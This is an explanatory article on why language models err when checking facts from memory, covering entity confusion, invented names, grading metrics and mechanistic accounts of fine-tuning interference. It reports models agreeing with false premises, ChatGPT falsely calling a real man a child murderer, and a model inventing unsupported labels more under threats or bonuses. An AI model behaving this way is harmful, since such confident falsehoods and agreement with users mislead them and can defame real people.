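# How language models fail when they check facts from memory: confused entities and invented answers

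## What it means to check a fact from memory

People use language models, which are programs that produce text, to check whether statements are true. A model can check a statement against evidence in front of it, such as a page of search results, or from memory, relying only on what it absorbed in training. Answers from memory can be inconsistent. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for some politicians born in New York. The list included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, ChatGPT correctly answered Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.

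So the model could produce the right birthplaces, but its list was still wrong. Llama 65B, a Meta model of that period, had the same problem on a larger set of list questions. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the single questions about those names correctly. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 newer models on 3,000 factual questions, asked first one at a time and then in bundles of five. Nearly all the models did better on questions asked alone. Within a bundle, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. These were small models, and the gap may be narrower in the largest ones.

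### What the model has to go on

Language models work by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of training as learning a probability distribution over text. Nobody enters facts one by one. A model has a fact, roughly, when training has made the words that state it a likely continuation. For example, if the training text often gives Chicago as Clinton's birthplace, "Chicago" becomes a likely continuation of "Hillary Clinton was born in".

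Parametric memory is the factual knowledge that a model holds in its weights, or parameters. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) contrasts it with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which people can inspect and revise directly. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights, so the only way to find out what facts the model holds, short of examining its internal activity, is to ask it, and the answer depends on how the question is asked.

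Retrieval means fetching documents or search results and giving them to the model as evidence. In closed-book work, the model answers questions or checks facts without retrieval or any other supplied evidence.

Entities are the things that facts are about, such as a person, a city, a company or a book. An atomic claim states one fact that a reader can judge true or false without the surrounding text. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) gives "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" as an example. "He was born there in 1960" is not an atomic claim, because a reader can't judge it without knowing who "he" is and where "there" is. "Clinton was born in Chicago in 1947" contains two claims, and a checker should judge them separately because one could be right and the other wrong.

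### Names for what goes wrong

A hallucination here means a false statement made without any sign of doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for this strict usage because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it, whereas a hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe Boston" does. But when they audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some writers also apply the word to text that departs from a document the model was supposed to follow. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes these faithfulness errors from factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world. A closed-book check involves no document, so only factuality errors matter for it.

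Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It should have abstained, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

Entity confusion means giving one entity the name or attributes of a similar or related one. Dhuliawala and colleagues write that when a model gets a fact wrong, the wrong answer is usually plausible, such as a similar entity. A taxonomy in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives the example of crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. Edison was an inventor in the same period as Alexander Graham Bell, who invented it. Listing Clinton as a native New Yorker seems to be a similar error, since Clinton represented New York in the Senate.

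In self-verification, a model checks its own answer using only the knowledge stored in its parameters. In one such procedure, Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions about the draft, answers them and revises the draft.

### Three ways to put the check

The claim "John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston" is false, but the Kennedy family's ties to Boston make it easy to believe. He was born in Washington, D.C. People commonly ask a model to check such a claim in one of three ways, and a wrong memory causes an error at a different point in each.

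The simplest way to check a claim from memory is to ask the model whether it is true or false. The model answers in one step, without having to write out Kennedy's birthplace. If it remembers Boston, it accepts the false claim and would reject the true one about Washington. But the verdict can be wrong even when the memory is right. Dhuliawala and colleagues show ChatGPT answering yes when asked whether Kennedy was born in Boston, then saying in the same reply that the birth was in a Washington hospital. It also gave 29 July 1957 as the birth date of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, but agreed in a separate exchange that the date was 27 July. They attribute these errors to a tendency to agree with the question as stated. The resulting pattern, in which a model accepts true statements more reliably than it rejects false ones, is called affirmation bias. We can't tell from a few screenshots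 of a 2023 model how common the pattern is, but they do show that a wrong verdict is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

A checker can avoid leading the model by asking an open question, such as "Where was John F. Kennedy Jr. born?", and then comparing the answer with the claim. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., so the check correctly rejects the claim that he was born in Boston. This method is unreliable when the model's memory is wrong. If the model answers Boston, the false claim passes because the answer contains the same mistake. If it answers Chicago, the check rejects the Boston claim only by luck, and would also reject the true claim that he was born in Washington.

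Comparing a claim with a recalled fact also depends on memory. To confirm that Donald Trump was born in New York City, a model that recalls his birthplace as Queens must also recall that Queens is part of the city. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison step on its own in *Judging Against the Reference*, where models graded candidate answers to questions against reference answers. When the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong entity, the models often failed candidates that matched the new reference and should have passed. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the grading model itself would have given, which suggests that memory was the cause. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is much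 smaller in at least one stronger model.

Comparison can also be too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list of acceptable answers was incomplete. A model that compares an answer with a single one recalled from memory may reject correct answers for the same reason.

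In reference-free grading, the model receives a question with somebody else's answer and marks it right or wrong. Suppose the answer to the Kennedy question is "Boston, the city most closely tied to the Kennedy family". Grading it is close to giving a true/false verdict, except that the false claim comes with a true detail, which may make the claim more believable. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, name two sources of error. The grader may lack the fact and so be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible fabrication, or it may have the fact and still return a confident wrong verdict. Neither error can be detected from the verdict alone. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) combines grading with an open question by having the model answer first and then grade the other answer against its own.

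### Two errors, and how to count them

However the question is worded, a checker can fail by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, does not distinguish between these errors, and it depends heavily on how many of the claims are true.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had models grade 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, using a database of measurements to determine the right answers. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so a rule that rejects every answer would score 79.6%. The table compares that rule with three models that saw only the question and the answer: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open-weight Qwen3 models. The last column is calculated from the two error rates that Han and colleagues report.

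| Grader | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 79.6% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 58.0% | 22.4% | 59.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims that the checker accepts and the share of false claims that it rejects. For Claude that is (69.3% + 88.9%) / 2, or 79.1%. Guessing gives 50%, and so does accepting everything or rejecting everything, whatever the mix of claims. Claude beats a rule that gives every claim the same answer by barely five points in plain accuracy, but by 29 points in balanced accuracy. The two Qwen models also rank in the opposite order when balanced accuracy is used.

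Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for a further reason. People often use a checker to compare two systems, and an imperfect checker shrinks the difference between them. If *a* is the share of correct answers it accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

measured difference = (*a* − *b*) × true difference.

The factor *a* − *b* equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. For Claude in the table it is 0.58, so a true gap of ten points would show up as about six. For Qwen3-14B it is 0.13, so the same gap would show up as about one point.

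The formula assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rates on both systems, but in the solar-cell test its error rates differed. Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of the wrong answers from a closed-book system and ranked that system first of six, although only 4.2% of the system's answers were correct. This test is especially hard to do from memory because many of the questions ask for medians or counts across a whole literature, which no model is likely to have memorised. Facts such as birthplaces should be easier to check.

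Balanced accuracy needs yes-or-no verdicts, but many methods return a score, such as the probability that a claim is true, and someone must choose a cut-off. ROC-AUC needs no cut-off, because it is the chance that a method ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose two false claims get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true claims get 0.5 and 0.1. The false claim has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. Using the method in practice still requires a cut-off, and a bad one can produce poor verdicts even when the ranking is good. Vazhentsev and colleagues add a measure that reflects how often the claims a method flags are false, because a checker that keeps flagging true statements is little use in practice. If a checker may abstain, readers also need to know how many claims it ruled on, since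 it can raise its accuracy by ruling only on the easy ones.

### Why anyone checks from memory

The usual reasons for checking facts from memory instead of searching are cost and delay. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that retrieval adds storage and computing costs. Vazhentsev and colleagues put the added delay at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims. Memory can also serve as a first pass. Badshah and colleagues let a grader search the web only when its uncertainty was above a set limit. With Qwen3-14B and a tolerated error rate of 20%, the grader settled about 45% of cases from memory alone on a set of trivia questions.

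A search sometimes finds nothing useful or returns irrelevant pages that mislead the checker. Relying on memory instead helps less than it may seem to, because a model has had little chance to learn facts that few documents record. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that even the largest models fail particularly on those facts.

The remaining use is in training. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a memory-only checker could supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs score well. A training run needs many verdicts, so speed matters a lot. But errors also do more harm, because if the checker accepts plausible false claims, training will reward the model for producing them.

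## The kinds of wrong answer

Some kinds of plausible false claims are easier for a checker to catch than others. For *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), Mishra, Asai and colleagues had 20 students mark the errors in 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. Between 60% and 70% of each model's answers contained at least one error. For 48.3% of the errors, changing one name or other detail would have made the sentence true. Another 14.1% involved things that do not exist. These models are old, so the rates are mostly of historical interest. The categories are also blurry, since annotators agreed on the exact type of error only about 60% of the time.

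The largest category combines two different errors. Mishra and colleagues' example is a wrong birth date for the footballer Lionel Messi, but the category also includes answers that name the wrong city or person. A wrong name usually belongs to a real city or person, and true statements about that city or person can make the answer look better supported than it is.

### A related thing of the same type

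ChatGPT agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, which is the wrong city. Naming a scientist's colleague instead of the scientist, or another book by the same author, would be the same kind of error.

The most common error in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of short factual questions about local cultures, was replacing a custom, symbol, dish or craft with a related one. Models often had the right region or topic but gave something better known worldwide. Wrong numbers and dates made up only 6.6% of roughly 43,000 wrong answers, partly because of what the questions were about. But when *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, the errors were tied more to shared institutions, awards or fields than to fame.

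A wrong term of the same type as the right one is hard to spot because it fits the sentence. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in answers from a science forum, for instance by changing "DNA" to "RNA". When asked to mark the wrong term, GPT-4o found it 47% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 13% of the time.

### Two people with one name

Sometimes a model gives the right name but attaches facts about someone else. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives an example from a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts, that researchers extracted from language models. One entry lists Eleonora Gonzaga (1493–1550) as an influence on her son Guidobaldo II della Rovere, Duke of Urbino. The system merged her with another Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622.

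A checker that takes claims one at a time can miss mergers like this. In an example from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024), Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of a man in American football. Each claim is true of some Dick Hanley, so a method that splits the biography into claims and checks each against Wikipedia gives it a perfect score. Chiang and Lee proposed a stricter score that requires all the claims that seem to be about one person to be true of the same person. This score was 8% to 16% lower for biographies by two open-weight models.

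Those models were given Wikipedia passages, so the mix-up was not a failure of memory, but a closed-book check has the same weakness. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is not really an atomic claim until it specifies which Hanley, and a model given only that sentence can't return one verdict for the swimmer and another for the football man.

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that a company shares with something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Amazon. They first confirmed that the models could describe both meanings of each name, then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth. They scored whether the model picked the right meaning, not whether the fact it gave was correct. On average, the models picked the right meaning 80% of the time, and 90.5% when the question also named the type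 of thing, as in "company Apple".

Sedova and colleagues also worked out which meaning each model favoured by asking it to group the names by what they had in common. Without the hint about type, the models picked correctly 85.4% of the time when the question called for the favoured meaning and 74.5% when it called for the other one. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing was a corporation. The models had less trouble with "Disney", probably because Walt Disney is more popular on Wikipedia than the company. But GPT-3.5 denied that Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that date as the correct one.

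All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and 49 names is a small sample, so we can infer little about current models from these percentages. Newer models may still have the same tendency. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), which tested reading rather than memory and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that models looking for people's names in a text were more likely to mistake a name for a place if it resembled a place name, or for an organisation if it resembled an organisation's name.

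### Names that resemble a famous one

A person's name can also partly match a famous name or differ from it by a single letter. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested how three commercial models handle such names. They chose 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed and created up to four control names for each. One control kept the first name, one kept the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated invented name that matched the person's region and gender. They discarded any control that belonged to a well-known person. They gave each model 121,594 prompts in late October 2026.

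In the first stage, the model saw only a name and had to say whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name. If it did not, but knew of someone with a very similar name, it had to give that person's name in a separate field.

In the second stage, the names appeared in short texts about ordinary people. The model had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only the text. Some texts contradicted the facts about the public figure, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave none of these details and mentioned only something like joining a choir, so the right label was "cannot determine".

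| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the public figure | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Claimed to know an invented name | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Linked a near-miss name to the public figure | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Silent text: gave remembered occupation | 0% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Silent text: gave remembered age bracket | 0% | 0% | 14.9% |
| Silent text: gave remembered country | 0% | 0% | 6.8% |

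The third row shows how often each model noticed that a near-miss name resembled a public figure's. The prompt asked for the resemblance, so a model that gave the public figure's name was following instructions, and the row doesn't measure how often the models mistook one person for another. The second row is closer to an error rate, but it may be too high because Wang and Song screened out only well-known people, and some of the invented names may belong to real people with a small public record.

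The silent texts give better evidence about mistaken identity. A model that mistook a near-miss name for the public figure's would tend to fill in the figure's attributes. GPT-5.6 Luna did this for about 1% of near-miss names, and the other two models never did. Luna was much more likely to fill in attributes when the name matched exactly. For example, it gave Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment from a text that mentioned only long walks and a small vegetable garden.

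Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied in this way for public figures' names, 354 were true of the public figure. Those 354 would pass a check against an encyclopedia, but nothing in the text shows that the person named is the public figure. If it is a private person with the same name, the label merges two people, as the knowledge base did with the two Eleonora Gonzagas.

GPT-5.6 Luna filled gaps most often for people who had been steadily in the public eye. For them, its rate for occupations was 30.7 points higher than for invented names, compared with 7.3 points higher for people whose page views spiked in a single month. Its overall rate for occupations rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points when the prompt included a threat to remove inaccurate annotators, and to 29.3 when it included a promise of a bonus for every specific label. Reminding the model that the person might only share a famous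 person's name reduced the rate to zero, and so did masking the name.

When the text contradicted what the models remembered, none of them gave the remembered fact under the standard instructions. So the risk for these models seems to arise when evidence is missing, at least in short artificial texts like these. A famous name could also affect judgements. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated job applicants with thin profiles 0.28 points higher for leadership, on a ten-point scale, when they had a public figure's name. Wang and Song had set aside 695 of the 995 figures to confirm their main findings, and this effect held up in that group. A similar effect in GPT-5.6 Luna, of 0.22 points, did not clearly hold up.

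### A real person with false facts

A model can also identify the right person but say something false about them. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai are harmless, but other errors do serious damage. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), the European privacy organisation noyb describes a complaint it brought for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian ChatGPT user. According to Fortune (2025), the question was "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT falsely answered that Holmen had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence.

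None of this happened. But the answer correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and gender of his children, which could make the rest easier to believe. Holmen told noyb he was most afraid that someone might read it and think it was true.

ChatGPT seems to have answered without searching the web. noyb reports that ChatGPT began searching the web for people only after the incident, and that it then stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that it is still unclear how the answer came about. ChatGPT may have invented the crime, or it may have drawn on reports about somebody else, in which case this would be another merger of two people.

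noyb filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that the answer broke the accuracy requirement in European data protection law. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. Correcting the model may not be simple. In an earlier case about a public figure's wrong birth date, noyb says, OpenAI replied that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

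### Names of things that do not exist

Invented names often look like real ones. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines 13,332 cases in which models writing Rust code used packages that do not exist. In 86.5% of them, the invented name was within five edits of a real one, and in about 61% it was within three, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Five edits is a loose standard for short names, since any two five-letter words are that close. In a third of the cases, the model left out hyphens that the real name contains. Earlier research on Python and JavaScript did not find the same closeness, so the pattern may depend on how programmers name things in each language.

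Models also accept invented names that someone else supplies. In *HalluLens* (2025), two Mistral models treated made-up names as real 78% and 76% of the time, much more often than GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B did. Invented names are especially hard for a checker to catch because it may have no fact that contradicts the claim. Mishra and colleagues note that one source is usually enough to refute a wrong name, but showing that something does not exist requires searching several.

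### Errors that rewording corrects

A model can make any of these errors because it lacks the fact, or because it has the fact but fails to produce it. Kim and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by rewording the question. If the model answers some rewording correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. If no rewording works, they call the error a confabulation, a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap. Other researchers use that word more loosely, for any fluent falsehood.

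The formal rule applies to one model and one question. Let *C* be the set of conditions under which the model answers the question: the original prompt, plus every tested combination of rewording, instruction and decoding setting. (Decoding settings control how much randomness goes into choosing each token.) None of them may add a hint. If the answer to the original prompt is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets exactly one of three labels:

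- Semantic illusion: correct(*c*) = 1 for at least one *c* in *C*.
- Expressed uncertainty: correct(*c*) = 0 for every *c* in *C*, and uncertain(*c*) = 1 for at least one.
- Confabulation: correct(*c*) = 0 and uncertain(*c*) = 0 for every *c* in *C*.

The right answer to "Where was John F. Kennedy Jr. born?" is Washington, D.C. Two fair rewordings of the question are "In which city was John F. Kennedy Jr. born?" and "What is John F. Kennedy Jr.'s birthplace?" "Was he born in Washington?" would be unfair because it contains the answer. The table shows four imaginary sets of replies.

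| Original question | First rewording | Second rewording | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | Washington | Semantic illusion |
| Boston | New York | Boston | Confabulation |
| Boston | I don't know | Boston | Expressed uncertainty |
| I don't know | Boston | Washington | Semantic illusion |

The wrong answer in a confabulation can vary, as the second row shows. The rule fits the last two rows less well. In the third, the model first gave a confident wrong answer, but the rule doesn't count it as a hallucination because the model expressed doubt once elsewhere. In the fourth, the rule assigns a hallucination label even though the model abstained on the original question.

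Kim and colleagues applied the rule to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book trivia and factual questions. They wrote 30 rewordings of each question but found that about ten were enough, since labels from ten agreed well with labels from all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the questions the models got wrong were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions stayed about the same at 64%. So the models could usually admit doubt about their confabulations when the prompt allowed it. But a single admission is enough to change the label, so we can't conclude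 that they would do so reliably.

A question is labelled a confabulation when none of the rewordings tried produced the right answer. A single correct answer makes it a semantic illusion instead, so testing more rewordings can lower the share of confabulations but never raise it. The measured share is therefore an upper bound on the share of questions that the model can't answer correctly under any rewording. For half of Llama's semantic illusions, no more than 13% of the rewordings produced the right answer. If each rewording had an independent 13% chance of success, ten in a row would fail about a quarter of the time (0.87^10 ≈ 0.25), and the question would be labelled a confabulation. With 30 rewordings, that would happen only about 1.5% of the time.

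Other methods may also recover some facts that rewording the question does not. In *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B consistently picked the right option in multiple choice for 60% of the questions it had answered wrongly in open-ended form. Multiple choice is not a fair rewording, since it shows the model the right answer, but the result suggests that the model had some knowledge of many of those facts.

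Lucky guesses can push the estimate the other way. A model that gets many attempts may guess the right answer, especially when only a few answers are plausible, and that guess would count as knowledge under the rule. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. The upper bound strictly holds only if the correct answers reflect something the model has learned.

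Kim and colleagues then used the labels to compare 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions. The table gives averages for the seven that rely on signs of uncertainty.

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
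| Corrected once detected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected once detected, "I don't know" invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods were best at flagging answers in which the model had already expressed doubt, where a reader needs the least help. They missed half of the confabulations that remained when the model could say "I don't know". The differences in detection are uncertain because miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points. The difference in correction is much clearer. It appeared even with methods that do no rewording, so it is not just a result of defining semantic illusions as errors that rewording can fix.

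Methods that rely on doubt in the model's wording were the worst at detecting confabulations, which express no doubt. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal activity detected them best. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. These methods still corrected semantic illusions more often, perhaps because the added material did not always contain the missing fact.

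## Why similar entities get mixed up

When a language model gets a fact wrong, its answer is often the correct one for a similar entity. This seems to happen partly because of how models store facts. Similar entities have similar internal representations, so what a model learns about one can affect its answers about another.

### From a name to a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that change them. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP) transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token by how well that token's vector matches the final vector.

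*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German". The paper describes a three-step account of recall that draws on work such as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). The account explains how a model answers correctly, but at each step the model can also pick up attributes of a similar entity.

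In the first step, early attention layers combine the name's tokens in the vector of its last token, so that the vector at "Merkel" represents Angela Merkel rather than anyone with that surname. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan", where a representation of the man forms at the token "Jordan". This step can mix up people whose names share tokens. The two Eleonora Gonzagas have the same name, so a model can tell them apart only by the surrounding text. A model that has rarely seen a name may also form a vector close to that of a better-known person with a similar name.

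In the second step, feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers add attributes to that vector, such as Merkel's nationality and profession. Their weights link the direction that represents Merkel to directions that represent those attributes. A vector that points partly in Merkel's direction will partly trigger the same links, so another German politician's vector could pick up some of her attributes.

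In the third step, attention extracts the requested attribute from the vector at "Merkel" and carries it to the last token, "is", whose vector contains information about what the prompt asks for. If an earlier step has added a neighbour's attribute, this step can pass it on as the answer. When a prompt mentions two people, attention could also take the attribute from the wrong name.

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, traced a related error layer by layer. They gave a small Qwen model a prompt in which the word "river" made clear what kind of bank it was about. The vector at the answer position first matched words about rivers, then shifted to words about finance. They suggest that words which often occur together in training pull the vector towards them. Their main tests used models of about a billion parameters or fewer and concerned word meanings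 more than facts about people, so they show only that this kind of shift can happen.

The second step also seems to be spread across several layers. Hochman and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on prompts like the Merkel one, but replaced the name's vectors at some layers with another person's, such as those for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers. For most facts, the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and a different, later set of layers could also produce the answer. So there is probably no single place where a confusion occurs, or where an engineer could remove it. The place may also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall relied mainly on early feed-forward networks in GPT-type models, but more on attention in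 Qwen models.

### A memory made of pairs

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, leave these details out and treat the whole process as one associative memory, which pairs subjects with answers. Each subject *x*, such as Milan, has a key *k*(*x*), the vector that represents it inside the model. Each answer *y*, such as Italy, has a vector *u*(*y*), which the model uses to score that answer as output. The store *W* is a sum with one term for each fact:

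*W* = Σ *u*(answer for *x*) *k*(*x*)ᵀ

Each term multiplies every number in the answer's vector by every number in the key, which gives a grid of numbers, and *W* adds up the grids. To recall a fact, the model multiplies the store by the subject's key and compares the result with each answer's vector:

score of *y* for *x* = *u*(*y*)ᵀ *W* *k*(*x*)

The model returns the answer with the highest score. Each stored fact raises the score of its own answer in proportion to the key overlap, which is the inner product of the fact's key and the key in the question. For keys of length 1, the overlap is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If all keys were perpendicular to each other, no fact would affect any other.

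Suppose the store holds only two facts, that Milan is in Italy and that Athens is in Greece. The keys for Milan and Athens overlap by 0.6, and the vectors for Italy and Greece are perpendicular. When the model looks up Milan, Italy scores 1 and Greece scores 0.6, so the model answers correctly by a margin of 0.4.

Now the model has to learn that Bergadena is in Greece. Kaplan and colleagues made up this city by combining Bergamo and Pasadena. Let its key overlap with Milan's by 0.8 and with Athens's by 0.48. Before any training, Italy scores 0.8 for Bergadena and Greece 0.48, so the model would guess Italy. One training step adds this to the store:

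η (*u*(Greece) − *ū*) *k*(Bergadena)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Scores of 0.8 and 0.48 become probabilities of 58% for Italy and 42% for Greece. The step also changes the scores for Milan:

change in score of *y* for Milan = η *u*(*y*)·(*u*(Greece) − *ū*) × *k*(Bergadena)·*k*(Milan)

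The part before the multiplication sign is the answer term, and the part after it is the key overlap. With a learning rate of 0.5, the answer term is 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29 for Greece and −0.29 for Italy. Multiplying by the overlap of 0.8 gives a change of 0.23 for Greece and −0.23 for Italy. The table compares this with learning the same fact about a random identifier whose key overlaps with Milan's by 0.1, assuming the same answer term.

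| Score for Milan | Before | After learning about Bergadena | After learning about the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Greece | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Greece now beats Italy for Milan, although the training example did not mention Milan. The step in this example is far larger than a real one, but small changes add up over many facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting an old fact grows as this ratio shrinks:

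margin / (η √(*S*/*d*))

*S* is the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old key, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the vectors. An *S* of 6,400 takes 10,000 new facts at an overlap of 0.8, but 640,000 at an overlap of 0.1.

The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts share an answer. Neither assumption holds in their experiments, so they use the formula only to predict which conditions should cause more forgetting, not how much.

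### The Bergadena experiments

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Kaplan and colleagues chose facts that Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model, recalled correctly however they prompted it, and facts it never recalled correctly. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on those peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the facts it hadn't known. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

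They considered three explanations. Training on unknown facts might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, the model might run out of capacity, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To decide between these explanations, they invented places and randomly assigned each one a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

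The model learned all the new facts, whether the places had name-like labels or random identifiers. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million. If the model had run out of capacity or learned to answer whether or not it knew, the identifiers should have done similar damage. Changing the answers from countries to invented names or identifiers made almost no difference. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the loss from a million facts was still 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 points for identifiers.

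But all the identifiers begin with "Loc_", so the model could have learned to treat them as a separate kind of question. Two intermediate conditions make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In these, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each name-like place with identifier tokens, then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts in each condition.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
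|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues measured similarity as the average cosine between the last-layer vectors for the new names and those for real cities. For vectors of length 1, this is the same as key overlap. They measured it before fine-tuning, so training can't have created the differences. More similar names caused more forgetting, as the theory predicts.

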